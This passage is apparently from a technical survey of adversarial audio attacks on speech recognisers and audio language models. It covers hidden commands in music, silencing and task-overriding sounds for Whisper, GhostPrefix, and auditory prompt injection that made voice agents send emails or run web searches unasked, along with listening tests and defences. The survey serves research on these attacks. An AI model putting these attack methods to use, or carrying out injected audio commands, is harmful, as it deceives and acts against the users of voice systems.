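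The table shows the results from the test rooms and from a second round of the listening study. Exact matches and word error rates are relative to the correct transcript for unaltered speech and to the attacker's sentence for the other rows.

| Recording | Exact matches | Word error rate | Listeners reporting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.4% | 15.4% | 6% |
| Robust | 63.0% | 14.5% | 100% |
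| Robust, with masking | 49.7% | 23.0% | 83% |

The examples made with masking alone, which had a 100% success rate as files, scored 0% in these rooms. So did those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Raising the L∞ limit by 400 instead of 300 increased the success rate of the robust examples to only 64.6%.

In direct comparisons, listeners judged the masked version of the robust examples less distorted 91% of the time, but most people still heard noise in it. The method also failed for 19% of the robust examples, which no longer worked in enough rooms once the penalty was added. The success rate of about 50% appears to cover only the other 81%. Physical attacks on images involve a similar trade-off. Qin and colleagues note that these attacks need more than 16 times as much distortion as attacks on image files.

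A stronger masking penalty does not always make an attack less robust. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised an attack across more than 700 simulated rooms, then tested it with a real loudspeaker. None of ten playbacks produced the exact target without the penalty, but four did with it. Optimisation with the penalty also took 11.5 hours instead of 1, so the extra steps may explain the improvement. The audio still sounded noisy, and Protopopov stopped before reaching an inaudible version because the number of steps was growing exponentially.

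### What a listening test can establish

Papers often conflate four claims: that listeners cannot make out the hidden command, that they still understand the original speech, that they notice nothing odd, and that they cannot tell the altered recording from the original. Only the last means that the perturbation is inaudible. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, called their examples "almost unnoticeable" partly because few listeners could identify the hidden phrase, but also said that the examples sounded like noise.

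Listeners' answers also depend on the other recordings they hear. In Qin's first round, listeners reported noise in 19% of the unaltered recordings, but in the second round, where the other recordings were much noisier, they reported it in only 6%. The researchers think the obvious noise made clean recordings easier to recognise. The 23% for masked examples in the first round is therefore not directly comparable with the 83% for robust masked examples in the second, although this effect alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

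Online studies also can't control people's hearing or equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of inaudibility requires a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. Its own online study tested only whether the recordings sounded plausible. By this standard, Schönherr's tests are stronger evidence than Qin's, and listeners in them could usually tell the altered recording from the original when they could compare the two. An attacker may only need the recording to sound plausible, since the victim rarely has the original.

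### Measuring audibility in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies still use human listeners. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which attacks detectors of AI-generated singing, recruited 20 people with a background in music. They judged 300 clips, half through loudspeakers and half through headphones.

*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids masking by using sounds too low in frequency for people to hear. On a scale from 1 to 7, listeners gave these sounds an average audibility rating of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean audio. The paper also reports that less than 0.1% of the added energy fell within the audible range, but this is less informative than the ratings because a small share of a very strong sound can still be audible.

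Others rely on automatic measures. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguise their changes as the natural echo of a room. They rejected masking thresholds because simple filtering can remove perturbations hidden that way. They did not test their audio on human listeners. Their evidence of inaudibility includes signal-to-noise ratios above 28 dB and an average score of 3.16 for speech on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. They calculated these figures against a version of the original with echo already added, which means they do not show whether a listener would notice the echo itself.

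Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, acknowledged that norms are a poor guide to audibility, but limited their perturbations by signal-to-noise ratio, which is based on the L2 norm. They set the limit at 20 dB and did not test the results on listeners.

A perturbation shaped by a masking threshold can still be audible. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) allows perturbations to exceed the threshold by up to 40 dB, which is 100 times the amplitude the threshold would permit.

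A learned measure may work better. Liu and colleagues trained a network to produce similar outputs for a music clip and its altered versions, and different outputs for different clips. Similarity scores based on these outputs had a correlation of 0.65 with their volunteers' comparisons of altered clips, versus 0.44 for the best existing measure and 0.26 for the signal-to-noise ratio. The new measure's scores still often differ from listeners' judgments, and it has been tested only on music.

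## Real loudspeakers and commercial speech services

Qin's group tested its robust examples only in simulated rooms. In 2018, two other groups played altered music through real loudspeakers and made open-source recognisers transcribe hidden phrases. By 2020, a third group had done the same to commercial voice assistants.

### Phrases hidden in music

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs. People often play songs near their phones, and radio or YouTube can carry a song to many listeners at once. The group attacked Kaldi and knew all its parameters. Kaldi recognized the hidden commands in all of the more than 200 altered songs when it received them as files.

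For the over-the-air test, the group played songs containing one of two commands through three different loudspeakers, 1.5 m from an iPhone, and gave the phone's recordings to Kaldi. The success rate, which is the percentage of correct words rather than of complete commands, ranged from 60% to 96%. One command, "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment", has ten words, so its best rate of 90% could mean that Kaldi got one word wrong every time.

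The perturbations also had to be much stronger. For the same two commands, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 15 dB in the files to about 1.5 dB over the air. The perturbation's power rose more than twentyfold, to about 70% of the music's, though *CommanderSong* calls it "slightly bigger". In a survey of 204 people, about 65% heard something abnormal and 40% blamed a loudspeaker or radio, but nobody identified any word of the commands.

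The music supplies part of the hidden command. When the group kept the perturbation but removed the song, the attack failed. When they started from silence instead of a song, the attack worked, but the result sounded much like the spoken command.

Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech, on which none of Carlini and Wagner's examples had worked over the air. They hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They played the clips half a metre from a microphone, and also broadcast them to an FM radio in the same room. For every pairing of clip and phrase, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as intended in all ten plays by both routes. When they did not simulate room echoes, "hello world" needed a perturbation louder than the music.

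The perfect scores partly reflect how Yakura and Sakuma chose the examples. For each pairing, they played about 500 candidates ten times each and reported the quietest one that never failed. A candidate that works 80% of the time would pass all 20 plays about 1% of the time, so a few of the 500 could pass by luck. Some of the reported examples might therefore occasionally fail in a new test.

### Searching without the parameters

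Both groups knew their target's parameters, but companies keep the parameters of their own assistants private. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech through queries instead. They used a genetic algorithm, as Alzantot's group had for single words, until the transcript was within two characters of the target. They then estimated the gradient one audio sample at a time. Covering every sample in a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per step, so they tried only 100 random samples at each step.

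The targets were pairs of common words. Within 3,000 rounds, the attack produced the exact target for 35 of 100 recordings. The group also reports an average similarity of 89.25% between transcript and target, but this is misleading because they divide the number of errors by the length of the original transcript. If the original has 40 characters and the target has 10, a 10-character transcript with every character wrong would still score 75%.

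The attack also uses DeepSpeech's probabilities for every frame, but a commercial service may return only text. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) raises the same objection to black-box attacks of that period, which relied on confidence scores that a provider could withhold.

### Commercial assistants

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a small surrogate model on a commercial speech service's answers to about 1,500 queries. They combined it with a stronger open-source recogniser, unrelated to the target, to make adversarial songs. They played these to Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, and tested IBM's speech service on recordings of the playback.

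The attack worked for 98% of the 50 commands, where working meant that the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. For 24% of the commands, the success rate was no more than a third. In a separate test with eight commands and the loudspeaker 5 to 15 cm away, the attack succeeded in 46 of 80 plays. The longest distances, each for a single command, were 2 m for the Echo and 50 cm for Cortana.

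A low success rate matters less if the attacker can repeat the command, as Yuan's group had suggested doing within one song. If each play has a 30% chance of working and the plays are independent, the chance that at least one of five plays works is 83%.

The table compares the three physical tests. For *Devil's Whisper*, it uses the test with eight commands.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Yakura and Sakuma | Chen and colleagues |
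|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Kaldi | DeepSpeech | Four commercial assistants |
| Distance | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 5–15 cm |
| Length of target | 10 or 12 words | 2 or 3 words | 4 to 6 words |
| Success | 60–96% of words | 10 of 10 plays, for selected examples | 46 of 80 plays |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.3–1.7 dB | 0.2–13.4 dB | 6.5–14.3 dB |
| Listeners who heard something odd | 65% | 32–56% | 82% |
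| Listeners who made out the command | None | None | None at first hearing |

Chen's group also mixed ordinary synthetic speech into the songs, loud enough that these mixtures worked about as often as the group's adversarial examples. On first hearing, 43% of listeners recognised more than half the words in the mixtures, so the attack hides commands better than the music alone would. According to the project's web page, the hidden commands become easier to understand once a listener knows what they are.

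Attacks on commercial products can also stop working without notice. Seven adversarial examples worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019, but none worked from July onward. By then, seven of eight ordinary mixtures of song and speech failed too, and the researchers suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech over music.

Later work reports attacks that work at longer ranges and with fewer queries to the target. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports an average success rate of 52% on five voice services, including Siri, without querying the devices. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) mentions that another group succeeded at up to 6 m, even with no direct line between the loudspeaker and microphone.

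### The dispute over transfer

An attack through a surrogate depends on transfer, which is common between image classifiers. In their 2020 survey, *The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found no transfer between copies of DeepSpeech. They trained the copies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values, and made 17,243 examples with Carlini and Wagner's attack. No example produced its target sentence on another copy, and the target never appeared among the ten most likely transcripts.

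Using the same starting values did not help, because graphics cards introduce small random differences during training. Projected gradient descent, intended to produce more confident errors, yielded more than 239,000 further examples, but none of them transferred either. All the examples came from 98 recordings and 11 target sentences, so the evidence is narrower than these totals suggest.

Some examples did transfer when the target was the transcript the recogniser already ranked second, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The transfer rate was 6.5% for low-confidence examples and 40% for louder, high-confidence ones.

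Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) investigated why adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognition systems in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They built a small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, changed one part at a time, and measured how many targeted examples transferred between copies.

| Change to the recogniser | Examples that transferred |
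|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| No mel-frequency coefficients | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer word sequences | 4% |

The results suggest that long outputs and recurrent layers are major obstacles to transfer. But when the group changed DeepSpeech itself, the transfer rate stayed at 0%, so the experiment shows which factors can hinder transfer but doesn't establish how much each one matters in a full-sized recogniser.

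*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) places more of the blame on the attack, which may have fitted its examples too closely to one copy of DeepSpeech. It cites *CommanderSong*, which added random noise during the search. The resulting songs for Kaldi also worked on products from the Chinese company iFlytek. "Open the door" and "good night" succeeded every time on two iFlytek products, but "airplane mode on" failed completely on one of them. None of the songs tested on DeepSpeech worked.

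In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found much more transfer between newer recognisers that use self-supervision. These models first learn from unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of the audio from the rest, and then learn to transcribe. The researchers made 85 targeted examples on two such models, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, and gave them to other recognisers as files. Six models pretrained on similar data got 50% to 81% of the words in the target transcription right. Two pretrained on different data got about 20% right, and four without self-supervision got 6% to 8%.

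The results conflict partly because the groups count success differently. If a recogniser outputs four words of a five-word target correctly, Olivier and colleagues count 80% success, while the 2020 survey counts a failure. The difference between models with and without self-supervision is still large by Olivier's measure. It also appeared when the group compared versions of a single design, Wav2Vec2, with and without pretraining.

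Their results partly support the overfitting explanation too. They made the examples using dropout, which randomly switches off units. Without it, the attack on the surrogate progressed faster, but the examples no longer transferred. Dropout did not help against recognisers trained without self-supervision.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that a precise target requires the two models to share many features. A recogniser can learn to transcribe from only some of the features in speech, so two models may learn different ones. Predicting the audio itself requires more of these features, so self-supervised models should have more in common. They did not measure this overlap, but they tested the claim about precise targets. On CIFAR-10 images, more than 30% of examples transferred when the attack aimed only for a chosen top class. The rate fell to about 10%, no better than chance, as the attack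 also specified which classes should come second, third and so on. In speech, an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript transferred 18% of the time, even between models without self-supervision.

Untargeted attacks are much easier. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied private speech recognisers that organisations build by fine-tuning public ones, such as OpenAI's Whisper. Using only the public model, they made perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, which raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Training the private models to resist such perturbations cut the error rate under attack to 27.8%. An early form of this defence gave little protection against attackers who knew about it and trained a surrogate model in the same way, so the group also trained on perturbations computed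 from both the public and private models.

### One perturbation for many recordings

Most of these attacks need a separate search for each recording, which takes too long for live speech. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for a single perturbation that would disrupt DeepSpeech's transcript of almost any recording. They went through 5,000 recordings in turn. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change at least half the characters in a transcript, they searched for a small correction that would, then clipped the updated perturbation to an L∞ limit.

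The table shows the share of unseen recordings on which the perturbation changed more than half the characters. The group also tried the same sounds on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network.

| Peak relative to the speech | DeepSpeech | WaveNet recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| −36 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| −32 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| −30 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

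Random noise with the same peak did far less damage. But Neekhara and colleagues only partly answered Carlini and Wagner's open question of whether a universal perturbation could produce a chosen sentence.

With live speech, the attacker also cannot know when the speaker will begin. AdvPulse, an attack that Li and colleagues presented in 2020, uses perturbations shorter than a second that work at different moments during the speech. The researchers made the perturbations resemble everyday background sounds and designed them to produce outputs chosen by the attacker. They tested the attack on systems that identify speakers or recognise short commands. These systems have far fewer possible outputs than one that recognises whole sentences.

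In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a universal perturbation on commercial transcription services. They used a small version of Whisper as the speech-recognition surrogate and added the perturbation to 150 recordings. It made at least half the characters wrong in 84.0% of recordings with Tencent's service, 84.2% with Alibaba's and 60% with iFlytek's. The same sound made six speaker-recognition models identify almost every speaker as one chosen person.

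In Sun and colleagues' work, the signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so the perturbation had about five times the power of the speech. The audio scored 1.63 out of 5 on an automatic measure of sound quality. The score was almost the same, at 1.625, without the masking penalty that Sun and colleagues say hides the noise.

They did not test random noise at the same volume, which might also have made many transcripts wrong. Loudness can't be the whole explanation, though, because an earlier universal attack, AdvDDoS, was even louder, at −10 dB, but succeeded on only 18% of recordings with Tencent's service.

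### Use outside research

Apparently, nobody has documented a criminal using an adversarial example against a speech recogniser. The best-known broadcast to take control of voice assistants used ordinary speech. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement included the phrase "OK Google" and a question about the Whopper, which prompted viewers' Google Home speakers to answer.

According to the web page for *EvilHarmony*, another attack on commercial recognisers, Google paid the researchers $5,000 and rated their method as high impact, while Microsoft rated it as low severity.

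Some researchers argue that real attackers have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that attackers rarely need to keep their changes tiny. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, could knock the sign over. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues reported that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, such as altering the logos on phishing pages. They asked researchers to consider attackers' costs.

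The *Devil's Whisper* tests support this argument. An attacker alone with someone's smart speaker can simply talk to it. Plain synthetic speech needed no surrogate model and worked in all 80 plays, compared with 46 for the hidden commands.

Hiding a command is useful when the device's owner is in the room, for example when the command is embedded in a song on the radio. Even then, Gilmer's point about tiny changes partly holds, because the change can be audible as long as people don't understand the command. In the physical tests, many listeners heard noise, but almost none recognised the words.

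The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Victims might notice only that an assistant had done something strange, and few would have a recording to examine. But an attacker would have to keep replacing examples when companies updated their products, as happened with Siri. An attack takes less effort if the attacker only wants to spoil transcripts and the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the attacker can use the public model as a surrogate.

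## Whisper and audio language models, 2022 to 2026

Companies kept the parameters of their voice assistants secret, so attackers had to imitate the models. In 2022, OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper with its parameters, and developers soon built it into many products. An attacker targeting one of these products can compute gradients on the model it uses.

### How Whisper differs from DeepSpeech

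DeepSpeech gives a probability for every letter in every frame, and a separate decoding step turns these into text. Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of vectors. The decoder then produces the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the sound x and on all the tokens before it:

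P(text) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Some of Whisper's tokens are instructions instead of words. Before the transcript begins, the decoder receives one token for the language and one for the task, either transcription or translation into English. The transcript ends when the decoder produces the end-of-text token, even if most of the recording is still untranscribed. DeepSpeech has no end-of-text token, and every frame of a recording contributes to its output.

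Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, at a time when a typical academic collection had about 1,000 hours. They added no artificial noise at first and relied on the variety of the recordings to make the model robust. On clean audiobook recordings, the largest Whisper model and a Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on audiobooks both had a word error rate of 2.7%. On 13 other test sets, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the Wav2Vec 2.0 model averaged 29.3%. Whisper also beat all 14 recognisers trained on audiobooks when the group added loud pub noise. The 2025 survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* calls a model trained this way "inherently robust" to background noise, accents and speaking styles.

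### Natural noise and chosen noise

Within months, Olivier and Raj (2022) showed in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that this robustness does not extend to noise chosen by an attacker. They compared white noise as powerful as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB) with perturbations from projected gradient descent at 35 dB, which have less than 2% of the speech's amplitude. The table shows word error rates on 75 recordings. The SpeechBrain recogniser has a design similar to Whisper's but was trained only on audiobooks.

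| Recogniser | Parameters | Unaltered | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

Whisper small made far fewer errors than SpeechBrain under white noise, but almost exactly as many under attack. As with Szegedy's noisy digits, random noise is spread over too many dimensions to move an input far in any one direction. The white noise is 56 times as large as the attack's perturbation, but it typically moves a five-second recording only about a fifth as far in the attack's direction. Even heavy noise in ordinary recordings almost never moves them far in that direction, so training on more of them provides little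 training signal for making the model less sensitive to it.

Increasing the model's size did help. The four Whisper models in the table were trained on the same data, but the large one made less than half as many errors under attack as the tiny one. Its 45% error rate would still make its transcripts useless for most purposes.

Olivier and Raj also made Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which struggled at first because the first token was especially hard to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled that token's weight in the loss. Later tokens are probably easier because the decoder takes the earlier ones into account, and a sentence that has begun "OK Google, browse" is likely to continue with "to". Depending on the model, the attack succeeded on 9 to 17 of 17 recordings. With so few recordings, the differences between models mean little. Olivier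 and Raj say they counted only successes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but they report an average of 26.6 dB for the large model, so they can't have applied this rule throughout.

A simpler attack targets the step in which Whisper identifies the language. At 45 dB, a perturbation that made Whisper medium detect the wrong language raised the word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in its training data. The transcripts were mostly a meaningless mixture of the true and false languages. The error rate rose less for English and Italian. One universal perturbation, at about 40 dB, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in all seven languages tested.

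### Short sounds placed before the speech

A universal perturbation normally has to cover the whole recording. Whisper's end-of-text token gives the attacker a shortcut, because if it comes first, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound a that has this effect when it is played before any speech x:

maximise the average of log P(y₁ = end of text | a, then x) over recordings x, on condition that ‖a‖∞ ≤ 0.02.

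Audio values here run from −1 to 1, so the sound is limited to 2% of the maximum amplitude. It lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 values. Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, up to Whisper medium in size. On 2,939 new audiobook recordings, these sounds stopped the models from transcribing anything in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases, while a random sound had no effect. The eight sounds also worked on at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, British television and a collection of volunteers' voices.

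Most of the failures were long recordings, and even their transcripts became shorter, falling from an average of 43 words to 25 for Whisper medium. A sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to silence another, although the group could train one sound against several models at once. It may also fail if the task changes. When Whisper medium was translating, its sound silenced 51% of German recordings but only 10.5% of French ones. Raina and colleagues point out that people could use such sounds to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to protect private conversations from automatic transcription.

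These attacks fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely. The attacker leaves the speech unchanged and adds a sound before it, where there is no speech to mask the sound. Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and quieter than speech, but they ran no listening test and expect it to resemble static. A listener who hears it may well judge it harmless, but that is a weaker condition than not noticing it.

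In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used the same method to override the task token. They set Whisper medium to transcribe French and looked for a sound that would make it translate the speech into English instead.

| Amplitude limit | Length | Recordings translated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 seconds | 42.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 seconds | 62.4% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 seconds | 98.2% |

Audio values only go up to 1, so a limit of 2.0 does not restrict the sound. The near-perfect result therefore needs five seconds of sound that can be as loud as the file allows. For each recording, Whisper either fully translated the French or transcribed it as usual, and a stronger sound made it translate more of the recordings.

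Equally strong sounds made for German, Russian and Korean switched Whisper to translation in more than 95% of recordings, but the translations were worse than its normal ones. In 167 Russian recordings, the translation began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared only once without the attack. Whisper apparently interpreted the added sound as those words.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the silencing sound less noticeable. On two small English-only models, they found it still worked with an amplitude limit of 0.005 and a length of 0.4 seconds. They then aimed for a shortened transcript rather than an empty one, by raising the probability of the end-of-text token at any of the first few positions instead of only the first. They suggest that this allows the sound to be as short as 0.3 seconds, or the amplitude limit to be as low as 0.00125.

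The evidence for this relaxed version is weak. When the group compared the two aims at the same volume and length, the relaxed one silenced the tiny model more often (98% against 80%) but the small model far less often (22.5% against 95%), although the search for the small model had not finished. Another of their results can't be right, because it combines empty transcripts for 99.5% of recordings with an average transcript length of 123 words.

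### Predicting the next words

Live speech leaves no time for a separate search, but a universal perturbation usually does less damage than a tailored one. Xie and colleagues tried to get around this in June 2026 with an attack called Semantic Gambit:

1. Record the first one to four seconds of speech and transcribe them.
2. Have a language model, Llama 3 8B, predict the next few words.
3. Feed the sound, the transcript and the prediction to a small network trained to produce a perturbation in one pass.
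4. Add the perturbation to the next three seconds of speech.

The attack targeted a Wav2Vec 2.0 model with a word error rate of 2% on unaltered speech. Using one second of speech and no delay, it raised the error rate to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Neural Voice Camouflage, an earlier method for live speech, raised it to 12.2%.

But the process takes about 0.6 seconds on average, so an attacker could not have achieved the zero-delay result. With a half-second delay, the figure falls from 35.6% to 16.3%. The table gives word error rates averaged over the four lengths of speech the group tried.

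| Delay | Semantic Gambit | The same network without text | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

At realistic delays, the text adds only two or three percentage points. It is also unclear whether this gain comes from predicting the words. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predictions with the recogniser's transcript of the coming speech, the best result fell from 35.6% to 23.5%. They conclude that the network benefits from having text, but that the text need not match what the speaker says next.

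They also report that Semantic Gambit beat projected gradient descent with access to the whole recording, which reached only 17%. With that access, gradient descent could in principle have found the same perturbation, so the comparison mainly shows that its search was far from optimal. Semantic Gambit's perturbations transferred to HuBERT, a recogniser similar to Wav2Vec 2.0, with error rates of up to 19%, but had almost no effect on Whisper small. The group did not test the attack over the air.

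### GhostPrefix

A sound placed before the speech avoids the timing problem, because the attacker can prepare it in advance and doesn't need to know what the speaker will say. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, extended this idea beyond Whisper in October 2026. They tested 13 open models, including versions of Wav2Vec 2.0, Whisper and Meta's Omnilingual ASR, with three aims:

- **Adding a phrase.** The transcript begins with the attacker's words and continues with what the speaker said. This worked on 97.6% of recordings, averaged over all 13 models.
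- **Replacing the transcript.** The output is exactly the attacker's sentence. The paper gives an average of 93.4%, although its figures for individual models average 94.4%.
- **Spoiling the transcript.** The average word error rate was 118%.

The results for the last two aims cover only the eight models with a decoder like Whisper's. Such a decoder can output the attacker's sentence and then the end-of-text token, which keeps the real speech out of the transcript. The other five models use CTC, as DeepSpeech does, and continue to output text for later frames, so a one-second sound can add words to their transcripts but has little effect on the rest.

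For the over-the-air tests, the group trained the sounds with simulated echoes, filtering, noise and up to two seconds of silence on either side. The group also kept each sound close to a phone notification or a car horn. A loudspeaker played the sound near a laptop while a phone or the car's speakers played the victim's speech. The target phrases were two or three words long, such as "Disable the alarm". The table shows how often the sound replaced the whole transcript.

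| Setting | Background noise | Whisper base | Omnilingual ASR (300 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | 90% | 96.7% |
| Flat with a loud air conditioner | 60 dB | 85% | 91.7% |
| Parked car, engine off | 46 dB | not reported | 96.7% |
| Parked car, engine running | 50 dB | not reported | 93.3% |
| Car at 40–50 mph | 66 dB | not reported | 73.3% |

The average is 89.5%, but it covers two models, and in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was only 10 cm from the laptop. When the attack added a phrase, the distance was 20 cm and the average was 91.5%. The attack also worked against Whisper base on the speech of five people talking freely, some of them non-native English speakers.

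People could hear the attack sounds and rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds. Liu and colleagues argue that the attack sounds could still blend into everyday surroundings. That is plausible for a single chime in a busy room, but the ratings show that people noticed a difference.

A changed transcript can cause errors in software that uses it. In one demonstration, a sound added the words "Give me a wrong answer" to a question about the capital of the United States, and a voice assistant replied that it was Albuquerque. In another, a note-taking program recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled. Zoom's transcription of the first conversation did not contain the added words. This shows only that the sound did not affect Zoom's recogniser, though the group takes it as proof that people would not notice the sound.

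### From transcripts to behaviour

The voice assistant in that demonstration converted speech to text and passed the text to a language model. An audio language model combines both steps in one system. An audio encoder turns sound into vectors or tokens, which the language model processes along with any written instructions. A user can ask it to summarise a meeting or identify a song, and some versions can also search the web or send email.

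Attackers try to change what an audio language model does, such as whether it refuses a request or uses a tool without permission. Their goal differs from that of an attack on transcription because a recording has one correct transcript, while an audio language model can give many acceptable answers.

Many of these models use a publicly available encoder. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, asked whether an attacker could succeed with the encoder alone, without access to the language model behind it. They tested Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper's encoder. They recorded a target phrase in a synthetic voice, passed it through the encoder, and looked for one universal perturbation that would make the encoder's output for any speech resemble the output for that phrase:

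minimise the average distance between E(x + δ) and E(target phrase) over recordings x, on condition that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.02.

E is the encoder, and the distance depends on the angle between the two outputs in each frame. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio's transcript then matched the target exactly, averaged over three sets of 1,000 new recordings.

| Target phrase | Success |
|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" (also counting similar spellings) | 72.8% |
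| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% |
| Random noise with the same limit | 0% |

The search also used half as much memory as a search through the whole model and ran 3.7 times as fast. Keeping the language model secret therefore gives little protection if its encoder is public. But Ziv and colleagues measured only transcripts, so they showed that the model transcribes the attacker's phrase, not that it would act on it. They tested only one model, and only with audio files.

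In April 2026, Chen and colleagues studied auditory prompt injection, in which a third party alters a recording that someone else will give to an audio language model, such as an online video or one participant's audio in a meeting. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask and has to keep the user from noticing anything. Most earlier attacks on these models were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer.

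Their method looks for changes to the audio that work across many user requests, and optimizes them to draw the model's attention away from the request. It disguises these changes as room echo. Some models convert sound into discrete tokens, a step that has no useful gradient, so the group estimated one by sampling.

Researchers tested the attack on 13 models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and Phi-4-Multimodal, trying to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing the user's request to misusing tools. Average success rates were between 79% and 96% on requests that had not been used to create the adversarial audio. The attack requires access to the model's parameters, but companies often publish their models or closely related ones. Audio made using such models also caused commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to take actions the user had not asked for,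 including web searches, downloads and emails. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

### Defences for speech

Some defences process the recording before it reaches the recogniser, like the two that Żelasko's group tested, and others change the recogniser itself. Most appear to work against attacks that were not designed to get past them.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input, which Whisper tolerates fairly well. In Olivier and Raj's test on Whisper base, it cut the word error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. More noise raised both rates. They describe this as a brief check and do not mention averaging the attack over the added noise, the method Carlini and Wagner had used to make their examples survive noise.

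*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight defences for Whisper small. Four are forms of adversarial training. The other four are a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies; WaveGuard, which applies audio transformations that tend to disrupt perturbations; AudioPure, which purifies the recording with a generative model; and a voting scheme. The table shows word error rates on English speech for three existing attacks and the paper's own.

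| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM, designed to transfer | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Silencing sound | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
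| Feature attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

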